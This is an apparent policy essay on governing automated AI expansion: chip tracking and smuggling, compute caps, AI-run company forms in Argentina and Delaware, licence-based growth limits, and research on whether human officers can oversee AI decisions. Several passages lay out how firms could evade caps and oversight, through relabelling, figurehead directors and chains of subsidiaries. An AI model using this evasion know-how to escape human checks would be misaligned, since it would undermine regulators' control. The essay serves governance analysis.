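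Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how a check can fail. According to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*, Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, got the impression that the company did not want it to see every box, and stopped selling to it. Huang says Nvidia has found no evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Location checks would not have settled the matter, because customers often left computers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, and a boxed chip cannot respond to a check. A register would need a rule requiring owners to connect new chips within days or let an inspector count them.

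The government's own exceptions may matter more than smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is about six times the central estimate for smuggling in 2024. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted China shipments of the H200, the more powerful successor to the H100.

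Export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China's government has no reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty it would have promised to help, but both governments would also have a reason to hide some of their own chips.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had not passed a law to tighten chip tracking by early December. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three relevant measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act is meant to reduce smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Both parties' leaders in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The head of an advocacy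 group quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

It is unclear whether the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location. Its supporters say it would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification. But a House committee approved a weaker version 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, accepts some of their existing security practices and lets the commerce secretary waive some requirements. Legislators were still circulating new drafts in November. A law like the March version would improve reporting but would not create the location system that a cap on compute needs.

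The Senate has also passed a bill to give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. This could work well against smuggling, which involves drivers, warehouse staff and accountants who know where the chips went.

The Commerce Department and Nvidia have acted without waiting for Congress. On November 16 the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

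### Better algorithms raise the ceiling

A cap on compute gets looser as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, based on a 2024 analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1.8 to 5.3. Aguirre cites an older estimate for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year.

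| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches one of 10^27 today |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 12 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| 3-fold | 6 |
| 5.3-fold | 4 |

Small models may improve much more slowly than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large models far more. If so, a low cap like MIRI's would last longer than the table implies. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of average progress would.

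Officials could lower the cap to compensate for better methods, as Aguirre would allow. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, his limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 within five years, and companies would fight every reduction. MIRI's treaty would instead ban research into better methods. Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Checking would become much harder once AI systems could do the research themselves.

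Limits on deployment may loosen even faster. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of running AI falls about 40-fold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, so the computing needed has probably fallen by less. But even if it fell only tenfold a year, a cap on chips that allowed a million AI-directed robots this year would allow ten million next year.

### Relabelling, splitting and open models

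A company could also evade a research cap by reporting research as deployment. The same chips do both, and an AI writing practice problems for its successor looks much like one answering customers. Calero's subtraction check would miss this if the company exaggerated how much computing its customers used. Calero would count computing as research if the company controls it and the results help its research. That could include almost all of an automated factory's computing, because the robots' ordinary work produces data for training the next model. Officials would have to decide how much of it to count.

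A company's owners could get ten research allowances by splitting it into ten firms, so officials would have to add up the compute of related firms. Owners could then turn to looser arrangements, such as separate companies that share investors and exchange results. Limits on training runs are less vulnerable to this, because the size of a run doesn't depend on who owns the chips. MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips has the same advantage, since inspectors can count chips without working out who controls a company.

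Open-weight models are a problem mainly for the deployment tax. Their developers publish the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. Suppose a company's best model costs $1 per task and an equally useful open model costs $1.50 to run privately. A tax above 50 cents per task would push customers to the open model, and the government would collect nothing from them unless it could also tax private computers. Governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so they could slow a factory that ran on one only by limiting the factory's chips, electricity or robots.

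*AI 2040* proposes banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with the same amount of compute could build comparable models.

### Would enforcement require mass surveillance?

Critics of *AI 2040* called its chip rules Orwellian. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax much the same way. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can check. Patients and doctors suffer from the paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules.

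Alexander guesses that chip regulation would raise prices by a few per cent and move the industry from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. He points out that some of the rules already exist. In January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers verify their customers' identities, prove that those customers verify their own customers, and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips go. He does not remember hearing any of the critics object.

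This is a good answer for large data centres, where the rules affect a few rich companies. Alexander accepts that the ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt the ban without the rule that companies must publish their research, which would concentrate power further.

His comparison with medicines does not cover MIRI's proposed restrictions on research, under which governments would question scientists about what they are studying. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that if there is no treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But a government that could decide who used the world's chips would also have enormous power. Aguirre concedes that his own plan would look a lot like nationalising computation.

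These rules would not cover ordinary computers for now. Training one leading model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Alexander, too many to link in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach twice its current level, *AI 2040* proposes capping it or having manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

Better algorithms could extend the enforcement problem to home computers much sooner. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. After four years, so could a good gaming graphics card, which has about a fifth of an H100's power. Enforcing MIRI's limit at the same level of capability would then mean inspecting private homes, and Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Governments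 would have to slow research into better algorithms or accept that the limit would weaken every year.

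## Who should be allowed to run a company without people in charge?

An AI system cannot legally own anything, so its chips, robots and factories must belong to someone else. Even when an AI system directs a factory, a person or a company has to hold the land, sign the electricity contract and apply for the permits. Governments decide who may form a company and on what terms, so they could refuse to let AI systems run companies without people in charge, or allow it only under licence.

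### What company status gives an AI system

A company can own property, make contracts, sue and outlive its founders. An AI system that controlled one could buy robots, rent computing power and invest the profits in another factory without anyone's approval.

Company status also limits liability. If a company cannot pay its debts, its owners normally lose only what they invested. This encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, but it also encourages risks that fall on others. Suppose an automated chemical plant earns its owner $2 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so the plant does more harm than good. But if the company that owns it is worth only $10 million, the owner's expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the plant is still a good investment for them. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax would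 close the same kind of gap between the harm owners bear and the total harm.

Every company has to register, so registration is a convenient point of control, but an ordinary company can name a human director and leave every decision to an AI system. Refusing to register autonomous firms, in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions without a person in charge, would keep AI systems from controlling wealth that no person owns, though it would not by itself slow the building of automated factories.

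### Could such a company already exist?

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law may already allow a company with no human members. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, and signs an operating agreement that binds the LLC to follow the decisions of a piece of software. The founder then resigns as its only member. The LLC keeps its property and its power to make contracts, and the software controls both.

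Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. A founder could also set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both. Each would then have a member, but no human would belong to either.

A court might not accept this. Legislators wrote the rules on memberless companies for short gaps, such as the months after an owner dies, and a judge could decide that the legislators never meant to let software own a business. Delaware's LLC law is also less helpful to Bayern than some others, because it normally requires the last member's representative to agree to continue the company. No court appears to have ruled on a company like this.

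Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objected in 2017 to the result rather than the legal reasoning, arguing that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility, assist crime and weaken democratic control. LoPucki wanted legislators to require human oversight. Brensing (2026) finds in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that no country has passed a law aimed specifically at the problem, but thinks rules on disclosing a company's real owners have partly addressed it. Those rules now do much less in the United States, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to it. Banks are a more practical obstacle, since they normally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening its account.

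### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's company law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Milei promoted the bill in the Financial Times as creating a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate and that would not need human shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

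The *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a draft from Argentina's executive branch, keeps more people involved than the phrase "without people in charge" suggests. It provides for two kinds of firm, the first of which is the automated company. Under Article 14, a company of any type qualifies if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its statutes and put the word *Automatizada* in its name. If its AI causes damage, the company pays from its own assets.

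Article 88 of the bill puts people or other companies in charge of every company, and Article 92 requires a company that manages another to appoint one human being to do the job. Article 102 lets managers leave decisions to AI, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system. Article 101 rules out strict liability, so managers pay for damage only if they were careless or acted deliberately. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires think the version that reached the Senate let AI agents sit on boards in place of people, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

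The second kind of firm is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs partly or wholly on rules written in software. Its members can hold digital tokens instead of shares. Article 260 requires at least one human legal representative to act for the DAO when a person is needed, but the software can make the other decisions.

Suppose a DAO borrows $20 million after it registers and loses the money. Under Article 262 the lenders can claim the DAO's own assets, but not those of its promoter, the person who set it up. The promoter has unlimited liability only for the obligations of forming and registering the company, and that liability ends once the company is registered. The legal representative is liable only for damage caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the statutes or instructions. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still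 can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the bill as keeping a human "on the hook for its debts", but this is true only of the debts from setting the company up.

In August the government gave way to its critics. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that the bill would require a responsible natural or legal person, according to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*. A legal person can be another company, but Bullrich also spoke of "physical" responsible parties, so whether a company could fill the role will depend on the bill's wording. The Senate was still debating the bill in early October. A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would make identifiable human beings responsible.

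### Delaware's supervised experiment

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which would have an AI agent as its manager and a single owner, either a person or another company. Delaware's Secretary of State presented the plan in Fortune in July with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm leading development of the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* warns readers about this arrangement. The Secretary would help decide which companies to admit, and Norm Ai sells AI compliance software.

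*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan under which AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would choose the participants. An AIC would have to hold enough capital, keep a log of its activities, and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test company and that the state does not endorse it. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. An AIC's owner would be liable for its debts only if the owner failed to fund it adequately or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law.

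| | Argentina: automated company | Argentina: DAO | Delaware: AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human required | A manager, or the person whom a corporate manager appoints | A legal representative | None in daily management |
| Who pays its debts | The company | The company, and the promoter for set-up obligations until registration | The company, and the owner after underfunding or abuse |
| Capital | Members choose the amount | Members choose the amount | Enough to satisfy the sandbox's requirements |
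| Activities | Any lawful business | Those declared at registration | Any except banking |
| Who admits it | A registry that may not add conditions | A registry, which must refuse it if members are not identifiable | A committee |
| Time limit | Statutes must set a term, which can renew automatically; companies that offer shares to the public need none | None required | Programme ends after 30 months |
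| Status | In the Senate, with changes promised | In the Senate, with changes promised | Introduction expected in 2027 |

Applicants could also ask Delaware's committee to exempt them from any state regulation or licensing requirement, according to Spotlight Delaware, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise that consumer-protection and criminal law would apply in full. When a reporter asked the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The committee could refuse such an application, but the published plan would not require it to.

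Why a company would join is unclear. Zeberkiewicz says the incentive is protection from liability, but the owners of an ordinary LLC already have that. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would provide the protection its sponsors intend. Owners generally remain liable for their own wrongs, so a court might still make an owner pay for carelessly putting a dangerous agent in charge. Jenkins also objects to shielding the owners of such a system at all. The firms most likely to volunteer are those that want legal certainty or a waiver, and the ones that most need watching could form ordinary LLCs instead.

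### Does registration make these firms visible?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times in June, arguing that legal status would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country granting it could become an "AI-state" governed by non-human corporations. Company law exists partly to make someone answerable for a company's decisions, and removing that person would leave a gap in accountability. Milei had compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with introducing limited liability. Harari replied that the company went on to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and rule the region as a private empire.

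Milei responded that a legal category makes AI-run firms easier to regulate, because officials can deal with a named company instead of hidden software. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez similarly argue that a legal identity gives victims someone to sue, and that a ban would drive the activity offshore and onto anonymous networks. The fear that a ban would do this is reasonable for software that trades online, but less convincing for a factory, which needs land, electricity and trucks.

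How visible registration would make a firm depends on what the firm has to disclose. Argentina's register would be public and free, and DAO members would have to identify themselves. But the files would leave out accounts and other financial information, so they could show that a company had automated without showing how many robots it owned. Inspectors would need a court order to examine any part of a DAO's software that was a trade secret. A company could also avoid the *Automatizada* label by employing a caretaker it needed for ordinary operation, and Article 14 sets no penalty for omitting the label.

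Officials would learn much more from Delaware's compulsory log, if they had time to read it. Limiting the number of participants would make the log easier to review, which is a good reason to start with a sandbox.

### What a restrictive licence could contain

Neither proposal limits how fast an autonomous firm may grow. A government that wanted to slow automated expansion could add a growth limit to a licence, along with stricter versions of Delaware's conditions.

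The licence would start with a list of permitted activities. Housebuilding could be on it from the beginning, while making robots or robot factories might need separate approval because it makes the expansion self-reinforcing. Delaware's plan instead permits everything except banking unless the committee objects.

Requiring owners to hold capital and insurance would make them bear more of the cost of any damage they might cause. If the chemical plant had to insure against the full $500 million, an insurer who judged the risk correctly would charge at least $5 million a year. The plant earns $2 million, so the owner would close it or make it safer. Insurers have no record of accidents at fully automated plants, and some would refuse to cover them. Those refusals would slow expansion too, but they could also keep out safe firms. One model is nuclear power in America, where each large plant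 must carry $500 million of private insurance and all the operators share the cost of a bigger accident. Critics of Argentina's bill complain that it requires no insurance, real-time auditing or record of each business decision, according to Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real*.

Both requirements should rise with the size of the firm. A company that put up $10 million for 100 robots would have $100,000 in capital per robot. If its fleet then doubled five times, to 3,200 robots, and it added no capital, it would have about $3,000 per robot.

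Inspectors would need access to the plants, the software and the records without getting a court order each time. The licence could limit growth to, say, 30% a year, and raise the limit when a firm passed an inspection. Officials should measure growth by something physical, such as the number of robots or the amount of electricity used. If they capped the value of a firm's equipment and robot prices fell by 20% a year, the firm could own 25% more robots every year without breaking the limit.

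Finally, officials must be able to withdraw the licence without causing a disaster. A court can dissolve a company in an afternoon, but someone still has to shut down its furnaces safely. Large banks have to file plans for an orderly closure. Autonomous firms could do the same, naming someone with the skills and passwords to take over or shut down each plant.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

A regulator has already limited one firm's growth until its controls improved. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, ordered Wells Fargo to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank had also charged borrowers for car insurance they did not need.

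To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to strengthen its board's oversight and its risk management, and have an outside reviewer check the work. Meanwhile, it could keep doing business below the cap. The Fed averaged the bank's assets over two quarters so that a brief inflow of deposits would not breach the cap. In 2020 it also exempted emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. The bank's managers first expected the cap to last little more than a year, but the Fed lifted it in June 2025, after seven years and four months.

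The cost to Wells Fargo was large. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, Bank of America's assets grew by 43% and JPMorgan Chase's by 58%, while Wells Fargo's shrank slightly. If Wells Fargo had matched Bank of America's growth, it would have had about $850 billion more in assets. At a 1% return, those assets would have added more than $8 billion to its yearly profit. This estimate probably overstates the loss, because some of the other banks' growth came from customers Wells Fargo turned away.

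The Fed could enforce its cap on Wells Fargo because banks already have to report their total assets every quarter, and false reporting is a serious crime. The total includes subsidiaries, so the bank could not lower it by moving loans within the group. Examiners already worked inside the bank. Wells Fargo also needed its American licences and deposit insurance, and it could not move thousands of branches abroad. Its competitors had no reason to defend it, since they were taking its customers.

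Such a rule would be much harder to enforce on an autonomous firm. Wells Fargo's assets had grown by only about 1% in 2017, whereas a company able to double every year would have grown about 160-fold while the cap was in force, had it not been capped. It would therefore have far more reason to cheat and to lobby. It could also grow without breaking the limit, as Wells Fargo did by earning more from fees. A robot manufacturer at its ceiling could sell designs and management to other firms and direct their robots instead of buying its own. The licence would therefore have to count every robot the firm controlled, including those it did not own.

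The Fed also acted slowly, imposing the cap more than four years after the Los Angeles Times reported on the bank's sales culture in December 2013. A firm that doubled every year would have grown about 17-fold in that time. So a growth limit on autonomous firms would need to apply from the day they opened and loosen as they proved themselves. And since JPMorgan Chase kept growing while Wells Fargo did not, a limit on individual offenders would do little to slow an industry.

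### Figureheads and chains of subsidiaries

The cheapest way to evade a ban on autonomous firms is to hire a human figurehead. In 1998 a British government review found that the 600 or so residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships. They could not have managed all those businesses, but company law required only that they be named as directors.

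Argentina's draft forbids hidden owners and people who lend their names to them. Article 21 makes both liable without limit for what the company cannot pay. These articles cover only owners, so they would not apply to a manager who signs whatever the AI produces. Officials could limit how many companies one person may manage, which would at least make figureheads more expensive. But even a conscientious manager might not be able to supervise an automated plant.

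A chain of companies can make liability worthless even if nobody uses a false name. Suppose a person puts $10,000 into a holding company that owns a Delaware AIC. The AIC causes $50 million of damage and has too little capital to pay for it. A court orders the owner to pay, but the owner is the holding company, which has only $10,000. Brensing proposes a similar structure as a safeguard, in which a holding company controlled by humans owns a company run by an AI. This would protect victims only if the holding company had substantial assets or insurance, which Delaware's committee could require before admitting an AIC.

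Argentina's Article 24 makes long chains of companies easier to create by letting one single-owner company own another. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal status if someone uses it to break the law, but under Article 3 they must do so sparingly and only for the case at hand. A growth limit would also need a rule like the Fed's that counts the whole group of companies together.

### Competing for registrations

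Governments compete for company registrations, which bring in money. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees on companies, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to the state's finances. Argentina hopes to attract large foreign funds and would let companies choose foreign law and courts, according to La Gaceta's *Milei busca regular las empresas de IA y blockchain*.

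A government that tightens its rules can quickly lose the business of registering companies. Large American companies preferred to incorporate in New Jersey until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed seven laws to restrain monopolies. Companies then moved to Delaware, and they did not come back even though New Jersey repealed most of the laws within a few years.

Something similar happened in Europe with minimum capital requirements. A Danish couple avoided Denmark's minimum by registering their company, Centros, in England and opening a branch at home. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to accept the branch. Tens of thousands of German businesses later registered in England, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needed only one euro of capital.

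Delaware's sandbox could face the same pressure. Argentina's draft would require registries to enter a simplified share company, one of the types that can be automated, within 24 hours of its application. An owner who could register that quickly in Buenos Aires might see little reason to wait for a Delaware committee that could refuse. When the trial ended after 30 months, Delaware's legislators would then have to decide whether to relax their conditions. By then, a firm that doubled every year would be nearly six times its original size.

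A government can avoid much of this competition by licensing the operation of plants instead of the formation of companies. A bank needs permission wherever it takes deposits, even if it is registered somewhere else. Similarly, Ohio could require a licence to operate any plant in the state that has more than 1,000 robots, whether its owner is registered in Ohio, Delaware or Argentina. The owner could re-register the company elsewhere by filing a form, but would have to move the plant out of Ohio to avoid the licence.

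## Would a legally required human officer have real authority?

A plant's operating licence could require the owner to name an accountable officer, a person who answers for the plant and has the power to stop it. That would rule out company forms that need no human, but it would achieve little else if the officer signed whatever the AI proposed. Governments already require a responsible person in banking, nuclear power and several other fields, and they give some of these people far more power than others.

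### Five existing rules

| Rule | What the person must know | What the person may stop | What the law punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company directors | Nothing in particular, unless the company's own rules require it | Anything the company does, by a vote of the board | Disloyalty and bad faith, but rarely carelessness |
| UK senior managers in finance | Enough to pass a check that they are fit for the post | Anything in their area of responsibility | Failing to take reasonable steps to control that area; recklessly causing a bank to fail |
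| American reactor operators | Their own reactor, in a written exam and a practical test | The reactor | Breaking safety rules or the terms of their licence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | What the AI can and cannot do, and the human tendency to trust it too much | The AI system or any of its outputs | Failures by firms, not by the person overseeing the AI |
| California's SB 947 | Enough to confirm the AI's case against a worker | A dismissal or disciplinary measure | Violations by employers, not by the reviewer |

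Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, though the rule does not apply to LLCs. Directors are protected from liability when they rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts, but they cannot ignore a major risk altogether. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The law student Imahn Milani Daeenabi argues that companies should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones.

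The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, in response to anger that few executives had been held accountable for their mistakes in the financial crisis. Banks and other financial firms need a regulator's approval before they appoint a senior manager, and a written statement sets out each manager's responsibilities. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. The government dropped an earlier plan to presume managers responsible unless they could prove otherwise, according to Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*. The article also quotes a lawyer who expected most people to see the criminal offence as a political gesture.

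Reactor operators have the most direct control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each of them for a particular plant and makes them requalify every two years. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and can shut it down without asking the owner.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. The Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, but the list does not include deciding to build another robot factory. The EU has postponed the Article 14 duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

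California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, partly because he thought its restrictions would take away useful tools, according to HR Dive. SB 947 bars employers from firing or disciplining anyone based solely on an AI system's decision. If the AI was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate its decision, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). An employer could try to avoid the review by claiming the AI was only one of several influences.

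### Fourteen seconds per decision

Suppose an automated plant makes one consequential decision a minute, such as changing a supplier, restarting a furnace or ordering another hundred robots. Running day and night, it makes 525,600 decisions a year. An officer who works 2,000 hours a year has less than 14 seconds for each. If the plant doubles its output and makes twice as many decisions, the officer has less than seven seconds for each.

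A law could instead require at least ten minutes of human attention for every decision, which would act as a throttle. One officer could then approve only 12,000 decisions a year, about 2% of what this plant needs, so the owner would have to slow the plant down or hire 44 officers.

How much the requirement slows expansion depends on how many people are allowed to serve as officers. At $100 an hour, ten minutes of an officer's time costs about $17, which a firm would readily pay for a decision worth thousands of dollars. But if officers need a scarce qualification, money alone won't provide enough of them. A country with 100,000 officers could run about 2,300 plants like this one, and if the number of officers grew by 5% a year, the number of decisions could grow no faster.

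Firms would respond by bundling decisions. An AI could submit one production plan for the month instead of 43,200 separate choices, and the officer could approve it in ten minutes. The law would therefore have to define a decision by its consequences, for example by requiring separate approval for every hundred robots a plant orders.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. People can approve every decision, monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, or only set its goals and review its overall performance. Monitoring takes much less time than approving every decision, but the officer needs some way to find the decisions that matter. An officer who reviews 12,000 randomly chosen decisions, at ten minutes each, has a 98% chance of missing any particular decision.

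### Do people approve what machines propose?

Even an officer with enough time might defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice when it is wrong or to overlook problems it fails to flag.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies give officials a false sense of security about faulty systems. He would require agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. According to Hindi (2025), Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

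People can defer strongly to an AI's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI that preferred some races to others. In each of four rounds, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Without advice, they showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington (2025). But because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants could agree with the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. They might have resisted advice that was obviously wrong.

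Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people catch definite mistakes. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures each, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers planted the errors and divided the workers into eight groups to test three influences: whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether workers had to correct the figures they rejected, and whether the most accurate workers could earn a bonus.

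None of these made much difference. When workers had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was 68% instead of 66%. The bonus had no clear effect, but it was only 75 pence. The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the accounting rules. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures, more than three times as long as the plant's officer would have for a decision about a furnace.

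This experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes people would have made alone. It does suggest that an officer would catch a misplaced decimal point more easily than a plan that looks sensible but breaks a safety rule.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. At most 9% of responses followed wrong advice. But the experiment did not test whether people notice problems that the AI never mentions, which would be a large part of an officer's job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did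 tasks from their own work, and strongest among paid online workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the size of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.

A trained officer who could lose their career would probably do better than an online worker paid a couple of pounds. It is less clear how much extra time would help. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

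### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in this position may serve mainly to absorb blame. In a 2019 paper, she calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

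One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The licensed operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had power. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on what their instruments seemed to show.

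Prosecutors made a similar choice after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They did not charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone instead of watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Harsher punishment does not solve this problem, because it changes behaviour only if the officer can affect the outcome. Suppose an officer faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 million fine, however carefully he works. The owner can cover that risk by raising the officer's salary by $10,000 or a little more, which is much cheaper than slowing down the plant. The fine would give the public someone to blame without making the plant safer.

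### Did the UK regime change conduct?

Senior managers in British finance do control their departments, so the UK regime is a fairer test of what personal liability can achieve. Regulators have rarely punished anyone under it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main conduct regulator, had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers by September 2020, according to its *Freedom of Information* response. Most of the roughly 49,000 firms the regime covers had joined only nine months earlier, however. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* puts the later total at 64 investigations and one enforcement action. That action was a fine of about £642,000, which the FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority imposed on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven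 years under SMCR*.

The FCA then opened fewer cases. HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, obtained figures showing 12 new cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. Since 2022 the FCA had closed 28 cases without action and acted in two. Linklaters estimates that the FCA is investigating the holders of about one in 5,000 senior-manager posts at any one time.

Managers say the regime changed how they work. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry, several of whom described more careful decisions and better records. Others complained that managers had become defensive and called in lawyers to protect themselves. The interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money" to take senior posts. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions.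 According to Mondaq, it also reported a real change in culture, but with less evidence of change among other staff.

All this evidence comes from the people the regime covers, who have an interest in saying that it works. Neither study compares them with similar managers outside the regime, and banks also faced stricter capital rules in the same period. The regime probably made managers more careful about keeping records, but nobody has shown that it prevented any particular failure.

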